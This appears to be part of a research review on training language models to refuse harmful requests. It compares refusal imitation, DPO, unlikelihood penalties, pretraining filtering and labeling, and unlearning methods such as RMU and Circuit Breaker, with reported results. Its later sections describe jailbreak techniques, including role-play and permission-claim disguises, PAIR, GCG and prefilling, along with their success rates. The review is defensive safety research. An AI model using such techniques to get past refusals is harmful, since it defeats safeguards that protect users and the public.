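DPO's loss depends on the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can improve while both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use "likelihood displacement" to mean a fall in the preferred response's probability. It is benign if the probability moves to an equally good response, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it moves to one with a very different meaning.

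The simplest demonstration used a single prompt, which asked the model to say in one token whether a given statement was something it would say. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, DPO trained the model to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" nevertheless fell from 0.85 to 0.01. Five steps into training, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained the most in all eight stable runs.

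The reversal did not last. By step 25 most of the probability had moved to a lowercase "no", another spelling of the right answer, and at step 100 the words that had gained the most were still variants of "no". In Google's Gemma-2B, "No" itself was among the words that had gained the most at step five in all ten runs, while a form of "yes" was among them in only a few. The demonstration shows that penalizing one negative word can promote a positive one, but not that it usually does.

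The cause lies in how a model computes logits. Each token has its own vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state, a vector that represents the text so far. DPO pushes the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1.2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". Moving the hidden state by the difference between the first two, (−0.2, −1), changes the logit of "No" by −0.2, of "Never" by −1.24 and of "Yes" by +0.2. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. This happens because the first entry, which represents negation in this example, is similar for "No" and "Never". Most of it cancels in the subtraction, and the small remainder happens to point away from negation.

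Razin and colleagues prove that, for a single prompt with one-token responses, the preferred token cannot lose probability if the hidden state stays fixed. Displacement in that setting therefore requires training to change the model's internal representation. Shared representations also allow training on one request to affect another, so a developer can't simply freeze them and expect the training to carry over well to other requests.

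### Safety training that reduced refusals

The same problem appeared when Razin and colleagues used DPO to make two chat models refuse more often. They took about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and had each model write two responses to every prompt. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or an answer, and refusals counted as better than answers. If both responses were the same type, a reward model picked the better one.

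The models had already received some safety training, so for more than 70 percent of the prompts both responses in the pair were refusals. One pass of DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. The training aimed only at refusal and included no helpfulness data that might have pushed the models toward complying.

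In most pairs the rejected response was a refusal, so the training penalized the behavior it was meant to strengthen. This result is therefore not a failure of penalizing harmful completions. But refusals in the rejected responses weren't the only problem. When Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, refusal rates dropped both times.

They also tried DPO on pairs of responses from a range of other models, in which people had labeled one response as a refusal and the other as an answer. This made the preferred refusals more likely, and the refusal rate did not collapse. The learning rate was a fifth of the one in the failed runs, so the better pairs may not fully explain the improvement. Still, the result fits the squeezing account. Harmful answers written by other models were probably rare for these two models, whose most likely response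 was usually a refusal, and squeezing helps in that case.

To find risky pairs before training, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let $H_+$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H_-$ the same sum for the rejected response. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_+ \cdot H_- - \lVert H_+ \rVert^2$$

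A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. Models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general set of rated chatbot answers, with scores that differed between groups. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost, without exception. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only the final hidden states predicted these drops.

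For the safety data, they adjusted the score for response length and kept the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores. Refusal rates then rose. Adding an imitation term to DPO on the full dataset also kept refusals from collapsing, but filtering raised them more. The filtered run used only about 18 of the 370 pairs, so it also involved far less training. That could explain why refusals did not fall, but it hardly explains why they rose. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs gave similar results, but when more were kept, refusals dropped again.

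A developer may be able to avoid the worst of this without computing the score. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than mixed pairs, so checking that each pair contains one refusal and one non-refusal would catch many of the high-scoring pairs.

### Endpoint probing

Squeezing and displacement describe how probability moves from step to step. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a penalty pushes in a consistent direction over a whole training run. Their method, endpoint probing, starts from the finished model. They collect its answers to held-out prompts, called endpoints, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ be the cross-entropy loss on those answers. They then go back to an earlier checkpoint with parameters $\theta$ and ask how much one step on a training loss $\mathcal{L}$ would reduce the endpoint loss:

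$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}\bigl(\theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)\bigr) \approx \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the dot product on the right is the probing score. A positive score means that the step moves the model toward its final answers. Because gradients add, the score for DPO is the sum of the scores for its imitation half and its penalty half. Comparing these two scores shows which half produced the final answers, but a separate test has to establish whether those answers were any better.

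Wang and colleagues first tested NPO, which has no imitation term, on two small Llama models as they unlearned 200 question-and-answer pairs about invented authors. The scores stayed positive throughout the 70 steps, so a penalty alone can steer a model toward a stable set of replacement answers. In the larger model, the penalty and endpoint gradients became less aligned as training went on, and the steering might not have lasted through a longer run.

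They then trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B with DPO on UltraFeedback. As in the pattern described earlier, the penalty half helped to steer answers only on prompts from another dataset, and only late in training. On those prompts, the penalty half at first pushed away from the final answers while the imitation half pushed toward them, and later the two switched. The pattern held when they sampled the final answers at random instead of taking the most likely tokens.

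Wang and colleagues found that removing either the penalty half or the imitation half while it pushed the wrong way made the models worse. They removed the penalty half up to step 3,000 for Pythia and step 120 for Qwen. In separate runs, they removed the imitation half from step 6,000 onward for Pythia and step 180 onward for Qwen. GPT-5.5 judged the answers against those of the same model before DPO. They conclude that each half restrains the other. They did not remove the penalty half late in training, when it was steering the answers to unfamiliar prompts, which would have been the most informative test of carry-over.

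The closest available evidence comes from a version of DPO that shifts weight from imitation to penalty as training proceeds. On Qwen3-1.7B, several such schedules won 84 to 88 percent of comparisons, while ordinary DPO won 72 percent. On Llama3-8B, they won 70 to 78 percent, while ordinary DPO won 67 percent. These results support relying on penalties late in training, but they seem somewhat inconsistent with the ablation, in which removing imitation from step 180 did harm. The schedule selected for Qwen also reached penalty-only training by step 200. However, it changed the weights gradually, and the checkpoint was chosen using validation data, so the winning model may have come from before the transition ended.

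All of this DPO work used helpfulness data, so applying its findings to harmful requests is an inference. Imitation might generalize more easily for refusals than it did here, because the same refusal can answer thousands of requests, while helpful answers differ from prompt to prompt.

Penalties behaved differently in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt. Both raise the probability of the model's better responses and lower that of its worse ones. The increases consistently moved the model toward its final answers and the penalties moved it away, so the two effects largely canceled. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalties keep the model trying alternatives. *SPS* (2026) reports a less benign effect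 under GRPO, where penalties on unlikely tokens concentrate probability on the most likely token and reduce variety.

When Wang and colleagues ran DPO on the model's own fresh responses, the penalty half of the objective took over late in training, as it had with a fixed dataset. PPO and GRPO also train on fresh responses, but this result, from a single run, suggests that their difference from DPO depends more on the objective than on the source of the responses.

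### Predictions for requests outside the training data

Ren and Sutherland also give a formula for how a step on one request $x$ changes the model's response to another request $x'$. For a single choice and a small step,

$$\Delta \log P(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x)$$

$G$ is the gradient on the logits for the training request, $K$ generalizes the overlap $x \cdot x'$ from the linear model described earlier, and $A$ converts the new logits into changes in log-probability. In the simplest case, $K$ is a single number $k$, and the logits for $x'$ move $k$ times as far as those for $x$, in the same directions. The response pushed most on the new request is then the most likely response to the training request, even if a different response is most likely on the new one.

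Suppose a model refuses a plain harmful request with probability 0.9 and gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.001. The model tends to answer a disguised version of the request, for which $k = 0.1$, meaning that a tenth of each logit change on the plain request carries over. With a step size of 1, imitating the refusal raises its logit by 0.1 on the plain request and by 0.01 on the disguised one. Gradient ascent on the harmful answer's loss raises the refusal's logit by 0.09 on the disguised request and lowers the harmful answer's by 0.1. The penalty therefore raises the refusal's logit relative to the harmful answer's about 19 times as much as imitation does.

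There is good theoretical reason to expect penalties to carry over to disguised requests more than imitation does. Imitation stops changing the model once it refuses the training requests, when it may still comply with disguised ones. A penalty that doesn't fade keeps changing the model, but this can ruin its output and would also promote refusals on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. If the model favored some other harmful answer on the plain request, the penalty would promote that answer on the disguised request instead of a refusal. DPO and NPO, whose penalties fade, fall between imitation and a penalty that doesn't fade.

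The formula does not give the size of $K$ for real requests and their disguises, which is the most important quantity. It also treats the reply as one choice, while a long reply has a different $K$ for every pair of token positions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the formula to over-refusal, considers only the first token of the reply to keep the calculation manageable, so it leaves out prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the first tokens. $K$ could be large because two texts share a meaning or because they share a format. In either case, a penalty on instructions for theft would also lower the probability of instructions for making a bomb, but it would lower the probability of the same bomb instructions rewritten as a poem only if $K$ is large because of shared meaning.

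## Pretraining experiments: penalizing, filtering or labeling undesirable text

Most of the experiments described so far penalized text that a model had already learned to write. In pretraining, a developer can apply the penalty while the model is still learning, and to millions of varied examples instead of a few hundred. This should make carry-over more likely. Alternatively, the developer can leave the undesirable text out, or keep it and label it.

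Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared penalizing, filtering and labeling undesirable text. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens each. These were base models, with no training after pretraining, so the experiment involved no refusals. Imitation here means ordinary learning from acceptable text.

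Each of the three tasks had an automatic scorer. For toxicity (insults, threats and the like), a classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. For personal information, a detector counted items such as email addresses, phone numbers and names. For Python code, a style checker counted violations of PEP8, the language's style guide. The training text for the first two tasks came from the Pile, a large general collection, and the Python code came from GitHub.

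### One bad sentence in a good document

Suppose 99 of a document's 100 sentences are harmless and the other is an insult with a toxicity score of 0.9. Ordinary pretraining trains a model to imitate all 100.

Filtering drops whole documents whose sentences have too high an average score, and repeats the rest until the model has trained on the full number of tokens. If a document contains 99 harmless sentences and one insult, the insult alone brings the average to about 0.009. That is above the toxicity threshold of 0.00078, so filtering would discard the harmless sentences too.

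Conditional training keeps everything and puts a control token, an extra symbol in the model's vocabulary, before each sentence. One token means "good" and the other means "bad". The model learns to predict the whole document with the ordinary loss. To generate text, the developer starts with the good token and blocks the bad one. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, his doctoral thesis, explains this as an application of Bayes' rule:

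$$P(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{P(\text{good} \mid x)\,P(x)}{P(\text{good})}$$

Suppose 2 percent of the sentences that might follow a passage are insults, and the classifier labels 95 percent of the insults bad and everything else good. After the good token, a perfectly trained model would produce an insult with probability 0.001 / 0.981, or about 0.1 percent. After the bad token, it would produce only insults. Conditional training therefore leaves the model able to write the unwanted text, and the classifier's mistakes limit how rare that text becomes after the good token.

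Unlikelihood training trains the model to imitate the 99 harmless sentences and applies the unlikelihood loss to every token of the insult, including words like "you" and "are". It is the only one of the five methods with a penalty term.

The other two methods vary how strongly the model imitates each sentence. Reward-weighted regression multiplies the ordinary loss on a sentence by a weight, $e^{R/\beta}$, where the reward $R$ is the negative of the toxicity score. With $\beta = 1$, the setting for toxicity, the weight on the insult is $e^{-0.9}$, or 0.41, so the model still learns to write it, but less strongly than usual. Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts the reward that the model predicted at each token. Its weights are also always positive, so neither method directly lowers a sentence's probability.

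### Results on the three tasks

Korbak and colleagues sampled 4,096 short texts from each model to measure how often it produced bad text unprompted. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Filtering ranked first or second on every task. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity a lot but barely reduced personal information or style violations, and the two regression methods did little on any task.

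The experiments measured general ability partly by how closely each model's probabilities matched those of GPT-3, a far larger OpenAI model. By this measure, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method on the personal information and code tasks, perhaps partly because the documents that survived filtering were repeated in training. Conditional training best balanced general ability with avoiding undesirable text on the toxicity task, and no method beat it on both measures on the other two tasks.

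The adversarial test is better evidence about carry-over. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, wrote prompts meant to draw out bad text, using the most successful earlier prompts as examples. After ten rounds, the unlikelihood model was by far the most robust on toxicity. The best prompts drew continuations with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the conditional model and 0.008 from the unlikelihood model. The unlikelihood model kept its advantage on a fixed set of difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection. On personal information, however, it was the least robust, and it was the only feedback-trained model that did not clearly improve on ordinary pretraining.

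A penalty can generalize very well to prompts outside the training data, at least for toxicity. But the same classifier labeled the training data and scored the results. A model could therefore get a low toxicity score by avoiding whatever that classifier flags, which may not be quite the same as avoiding offensive content.

The penalty also hurt performance on other tasks. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, the unlikelihood model for toxicity had very low accuracy, while the one for personal information matched ordinary pretraining. Korbak and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The table gives the average score over those tasks and, separately, the score for judging whether a movie review is positive or negative.

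| Pretraining objective | Average, toxicity models | Movie reviews, toxicity models | Average, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 89.0 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 87.2 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 81.9 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 84.8 | 70.1 |

A model with no pretraining scored 79.9 on the movie reviews, so the toxicity penalty removed most of the benefit of pretraining on that task. The two regression methods had lower average scores than the penalty but did better on the reviews. This suggests that the penalty particularly damaged the model's understanding of negative language, much of which is harmless.

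### Why the penalty may have worked so unevenly

Korbak and colleagues report the unevenness without explaining it, so what follows is interpretation.

One likely factor is what replaces a penalized token. Toxic sentences draw on a fairly small stock of insults, and when an insult is penalized, the next most likely word is often harmless. But in personal information such as a phone number, all ten digits may be about equally likely partway through, so penalizing the digit in the training text mostly shifts probability to the other nine, and the result is still a phone number. Names have a similar problem because there are thousands of them, each improbable, and the unlikelihood loss barely lowers the probability of tokens that are already improbable. This doesn't explain why the model was no safer than an ordinary one under attack.

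The threshold of 0.00078 may explain the damage to general ability, because training penalized some sentences that the classifier rated 99.9 percent likely to be harmless. Conditional training used an even lower threshold, 0.00056, but did little damage. The model can still learn from a harmless sentence that has the wrong label, but penalizing that sentence trains the model to avoid ordinary language.

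The penalty's weight was 0.01 for code and 1 for the other tasks, so a small effect on code is not surprising. Style violations are also hard to assign to individual tokens, since a line can be too long without any single token being wrong.

Harmful instructions are probably more like personal information and code than like insults. Most of their words are ordinary technical vocabulary, and the harm comes from how the words are combined. If so, the excellent result on toxicity is a poor guide to how well token penalties would work on dangerous instructions.

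### Feedback throughout pretraining or only at the end

Developers usually add safety training after pretraining. To test that order, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models after 50 or 90 percent of their training tokens and trained them on the remaining tokens with each of the five feedback objectives. On personal information, where a lower score is better, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013. The best score was 0.0018 when feedback began halfway through training and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth.

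The paper gives the length of that last run as 3.3 billion tokens, and Korbak repeats the figure in his thesis. The correct figure must be about 330 million, because the whole training budget was 3.32 billion tokens and the paper's description of the setup gives 300 million for this run. The paper also describes early feedback as two to three times as effective as the short run, but the ratio of 0.0023 to 0.0013 is about 1.8.

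The advantage was larger under adversarial prompts. On personal information, the model trained with feedback throughout reached after ten rounds of these prompts the score that a fine-tuned model had after one.

These comparisons don't isolate timing, because the models that started earlier also received two or ten times as much feedback. The short run was also at a disadvantage because adding control tokens to a trained model made it noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the run. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning but left it out because the results weren't competitive, so the experiment doesn't compare early feedback with RLHF as developers now practice it. Even the short run devoted a tenth of all training to feedback, far more than was usual at the time.

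### Rewriting, refusals and harmfulness tags

Later work developed labeling much further than the penalty. Researchers often call labeling "metadata conditioning" because the label is information about the text, not part of it. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined labels with rewritten data in models of 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times the size of the earlier models. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and treated it according to its score. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote moderately harmful text to keep the information and explain the danger. One example turns the caption of a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewritten texts totaled about 100 billion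 tokens.

Maini and colleagues turned text with a score of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and gives a reason. These dialogues bring refusal imitation into pretraining. To vary the format, they often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations. They also turned the refusals into essays and articles on why the requested behavior is wrong, which they call moral education.

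Finally, they inserted a harmfulness tag at random positions in unsafe text, with the insertions amounting to 5 percent of the text's length. When the model generates text, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and at each step discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. Like conditional training, this method trains the model to recognize harmful text, then avoids that text during generation. No part of the training directly lowers the probability of harmful text.

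The base model's attack success rate was 11 percent, compared with 44 percent after standard pretraining. All the models then received the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, and the rates fell close to zero. The differences returned when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, grade-school math problems with no harmful content. The table shows the rates after this fine-tuning as the researchers added each kind of data.

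| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after math fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus harmfulness tags | 8.4% |

In Maini and colleagues' experiments, moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, while refusals lowered it by 8.5 and rewriting by 10.2 compared with filtering alone. These numbers don't support their claim that moral education gave the largest gain among the data changes. The additions came in a fixed order, so the results also don't show what each kind of data would achieve alone.

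The tags helped much more when they were introduced in pretraining than when they were introduced later. A model with standard pretraining that was given the tags only in instruction tuning had an attack success rate of about 30 percent after the math training. The 8.4 percent presumably also depends on SafeBeam, since a tag does little unless something acts on it during generation. Anyone who downloads the model can switch SafeBeam off.

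Safety pretraining did not increase refusals on 300 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in such refusals.

The refusal step is the most relevant to the comparison with penalties. All six models had imitated refusals in instruction tuning, and those refusals were fragile. Including varied refusals in pretraining made the behavior last longer. Refusal imitation therefore seems to be weak at least partly because it is used late and in a narrow format. *Safety Pretraining* includes no model trained with unlikelihood or another penalty, so it doesn't show whether a penalty applied as early and as broadly would have worked better.

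### When to introduce safety data

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety data should always be present from the first token, as Korbak and colleagues' results might suggest, using the same data and model size. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens, beginning with only safe text, and received the rewritten text and refusals from the start, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent or never.

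With ordinary sampling, the base models and instruction-tuned models were safest when the new data was introduced after 20 or 60 percent of training. After fine-tuning on math problems, introducing it at 20 percent worked best. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, consistent with the increase from 38.8 to 43.8 percent in the earlier study. With SafeBeam, introducing the data and tags at the start of training worked best, probably because the model then had the most time to learn what the tag means.

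Sam and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. With SafeBeam, models that started at 20 or 60 percent resisted this attack much better than the others, so the best schedule for plain requests under SafeBeam was not the best against GCG. With ordinary sampling, the timing made no noticeable difference to how well models resisted the attack.

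Models that started later saw less safety data, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. However, more safety data did not consistently make models safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. General ability declined little or not at all. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2 percent with an immediate start and 36.1 percent with only safe text.

Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell safe from unsafe text using only the model's internal state. The probes worked best on models that had seen the tags from the start. These models were not the safest under ordinary sampling, however, so a model can evidently represent harmfulness clearly without using that information to avoid harmful output.

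### Filtering dangerous knowledge

Filtering did badly in both of those studies, but it has worked well for keeping dangerous knowledge out of models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the models still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes them as ten times as robust to this kind of attack as models protected by the best safeguards added after pretraining.

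The two sets of results are compatible because filtering can limit what a model is able to do without teaching it when to decline. Instructions for growing a virus require facts, and a model can't supply facts it never learned. Writing an insult or agreeing to a bad request takes no special knowledge, and a model that has never seen such things may fail to recognize them.

Rathi and Radford dealt with bad sentences in otherwise good documents by labeling individual tokens instead of dropping whole documents. They either ignored the loss on unwanted tokens, which is called masking, or ignored the loss and also replaced the tokens with a placeholder. They tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trying to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology.

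For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did, and its effect grew with model size. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

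Penalties are usually used in unlearning. Token filtering was also ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method applied to an already trained model.

Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering to remove medical knowledge generalized better from medical refusal training than the unfiltered model did. They had expected that a model without medical knowledge might struggle to learn these refusals. Earlier studies had found that models with less toxic text in their pretraining were harder to teach to refuse toxic requests. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can easily distinguish an entire topic it knows little about from everything else, whereas toxicity can appear in a conversation about anything. If this explanation is right, refusal imitation should generalize best where the forbidden material forms a distinct subject.

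Developers of large models filter pretraining data, but not always for dangerous knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data. The company filtered out sexual content and sensitive personal information but postponed filters for specific harms until future models. Beam scored 61 percent on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models. Its safety on such topics therefore depends heavily on the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after pretraining.

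### Unlikelihood in a larger model

Masking is a better comparison for a penalty than ordinary pretraining is. Masking and penalizing both stop the model from imitating an unwanted token, but only the penalty pushes the token's probability down. Any difference between them on the same tokens would be the effect of that push.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, came close to this comparison with OLMo 1B, an open model with about eight times as many parameters as Korbak and colleagues' models. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining and replaced about 5 percent of the text with Reddit discussions containing toxic sentences. One version masked the loss on toxic tokens, and another applied the unlikelihood loss to them. In both, the toxic words stayed in the model's context when it predicted the harmless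 ones that followed.

Both versions wrote less toxic text than a model that imitated all the Reddit data, and linear probes could detect toxicity more accurately from their internal states. But the original OLMo, which never saw the Reddit data, wrote the least toxic text. In this experiment, penalizing toxic text did not make the model less toxic than leaving that text out. The toxicity scorer differed from the classifier that labeled the training data, which removes one of the doubts about the earlier study.

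The penalty again worsened language modeling. Perplexity on harmless Reddit text was 17.91 with unlikelihood and 17.14 with masking, although the two were nearly equal on the model's usual training text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushed the model away from anything that resembled Reddit. Penalizing sentences that were only possibly toxic had also made the model slightly worse, so they limited the penalty to sentences with a toxicity score above 0.99. This supports the idea that the very low threshold in the 2023 experiment caused much of the damage there.

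The experiment has clear limits as a retest at scale. The penalty covered only about 34 million tokens at the end of pretraining, while the 2023 models received it throughout. Masking also covered the possibly toxic sentences, which the unlikelihood model was trained to imitate as normal, so the two methods did not treat the same tokens. The experiment also tested toxicity again, the one task on which unlikelihood had already done well. It is still unknown whether a carefully targeted penalty from the start of pretraining would suppress dangerous instructions in a model of several billion parameters.

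## Tests on harmful topics left out of training

Pretraining experiments are expensive, and few have dealt with dangerous instructions. Fine-tuning experiments have covered them, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. Researchers train a model to withhold answers to some harmful requests and then test it on others. Penalizing harmful completions has usually worked much better than imitating refusals in these tests, but researchers also disguise many of the new requests, and most of the difference between the methods comes from the disguises.

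### Early work with gradient ascent

Yao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of question-and-answer pairs, and tested their models on 200 held-out prompts from the same collection. The share of harmful replies fell from 53 to 3 percent for OPT-1.3B and from 51.5 to 1 percent for Llama 2 7B. They concluded that the models had forgotten the concept of harmful behavior, not just the training examples.

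That conclusion is too strong, because most of the replies were whitespace or nonsense, which a model can produce without any concept of harm. In a comparison run, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-2.7B on ordinary books with no penalty. Its rate of harmful replies to the unseen prompts fell from 52.5 to 16 percent, apparently because it had become worse at answering questions in general. They also found that when the harmful and harmless training examples have different formats, a model can learn to produce nonsense for one format and normal text for the other, whatever the content.

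*Eraser* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) used gradient ascent to defend Llama 2 7B Chat against disguised harmful requests. The training requests came from AdvBench, a standard list of 520 harmful requests, and an uncensored model wrote the answers. *Eraser* added random text before and after each request to imitate a disguise. Because gradient ascent has no lower bound, it stopped the penalty at a set threshold. Two other loss terms preserved the model's original refusals and its answers to harmless questions about things named in the harmful text.

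Lu and colleagues made their new test requests by rewording 139 topics from the training data, so the test measured carry-over to new wording, not new topics. Their method cut the success rate of persuasion-based disguises on these requests from 77 to 8 percent. A model trained to imitate refusals to other kinds of disguise reached 18 percent, so imitation achieved most of the same reduction. They also tried the earlier method from Yao and colleagues, including a term that trains the model to give unrelated answers. It reduced the success rate of persuasion to 20 percent but raised the rate for a fixed role-play disguise from 24 to 29 percent.

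In the most useful experiment in *Eraser*, Lu and colleagues applied gradient ascent to strings of random tokens instead of harmful answers. The success rate of the role-play disguise on the original requests fell from 19.6 to 5.4 percent, even though the penalized text had no meaning. The model's average score on seven general tests also fell by about two points. When they added the two preserving terms, general ability recovered and the success rate returned to 19 percent. With real harmful answers and the same two terms, the success rate was 0.6 percent. Damage to a model can therefore look like safety, so anyone claiming carry-over needs to show that the model still works normally.

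### The design of the ripple-effect study

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of refusal imitation and penalties on new requests. They took 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and randomly chose 100 for training. None of the training requests were disguised. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a refusal with reasons and an uncensored version of Llama 3 wrote a harmful answer. The researchers checked the refusals and answers by hand. They added 1,000 ordinary dialogues as a retain set and trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3.

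The other 100 requests tested whether the safety training carried over to topics it had left out. Zhang and colleagues posed them plainly and in ten hand-written disguises, such as role-play, claims of special permission and rules about the format of the reply. They also used automated attacks and prefilling. In one automated attack, PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies. A classifier with a reported accuracy of about 94.5 percent labeled the replies as harmful or harmless.

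The refusal imitation run used example refusals and the retain set. Safe Unlearning used both and added an NPO penalty on the harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues also tested DPO with a large and a small $\beta$, and two methods that act on the model's hidden states.

One of these is RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced for removing hazardous knowledge. *WMDP* measures such knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. RMU is still a common baseline, for example in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). Let $h_{\text{old}}$ be the original model's hidden state at some layer and $h_{\text{new}}$ the trained model's. For each token of a harmful answer, RMU minimizes

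$$\lVert h_{\text{new}} - c\,u \rVert^2,$$

where $u$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its size. On harmless text, it instead minimizes $\lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$, which keeps the hidden states as they were.

The other is Circuit Breaker, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. It also preserves hidden states on harmless text, but on harmful answers its loss is

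$$\max\bigl(0, \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\bigr).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training turns the hidden state away from its original direction until the two are at right angles. Zou and colleagues preferred this to RMU's random target because RMU needs careful tuning of $c$.

The RMU and Circuit Breaker losses contain no term for token probability, but they change the hidden states that later layers receive. Those states no longer support the harmful answer, so its probability falls sharply. Both methods therefore work as penalties, and neither trains the model to imitate refusals or specifies what it should write instead.

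### Results on the unseen requests

The table gives attack success rates on the 100 unseen requests, followed by the share of harmless XSTest prompts each model refused. All figures are percentages, with Mistral first and Llama second. The models with no added safety training were fine-tuned only on the ordinary dialogues, which may have weakened their original safety.

| Method | Hand-written disguises | Repeated rewriting | Prefilling | Harmless prompts refused |
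|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 74.2 / 67.8 | 73 / 80 | 92 / 87 | 2.8 / 4.0 |
| Refusal imitation | 27.3 / 54.3 | 65 / 69 | 85 / 88 | 5.6 / 4.4 |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 7.7 / 24.1 | 41 / 48 | 0 / 12 | 17.6 / 8.8 |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 0.4 / 0.2 | 25 / 14 | 0 / 0 | 24.4 / 35.6 |
| RMU | 14.6 / 0.5 | 52 / 9 | 3 / 0 | 2.0 / 11.6 |
| Circuit Breaker | 7.4 / 3.9 | 19 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 10.0 / 5.2 |
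| Safe Unlearning | 1.7 / 0.8 | 26 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 7.2 / 29.6 |

The test used ten disguises on each of 100 requests, for 1,000 attempts in total. Llama gave a harmful answer 543 times after training to imitate refusals and 8 times when the training also penalized harmful completions, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The difference may have little to do with new topics. After refusal imitation, Llama's rate on training requests in the same disguises was 56 percent, about the same as on unseen requests. Mistral's was 23.2 percent on training requests and 27.3 percent on unseen ones. Refusal imitation therefore worked almost as well on new requests as on those it was trained on, but disguises easily got around it in both cases. The experiment is strong evidence that penalties hold up better against disguises, but only weak evidence that they generalize better to new topics.

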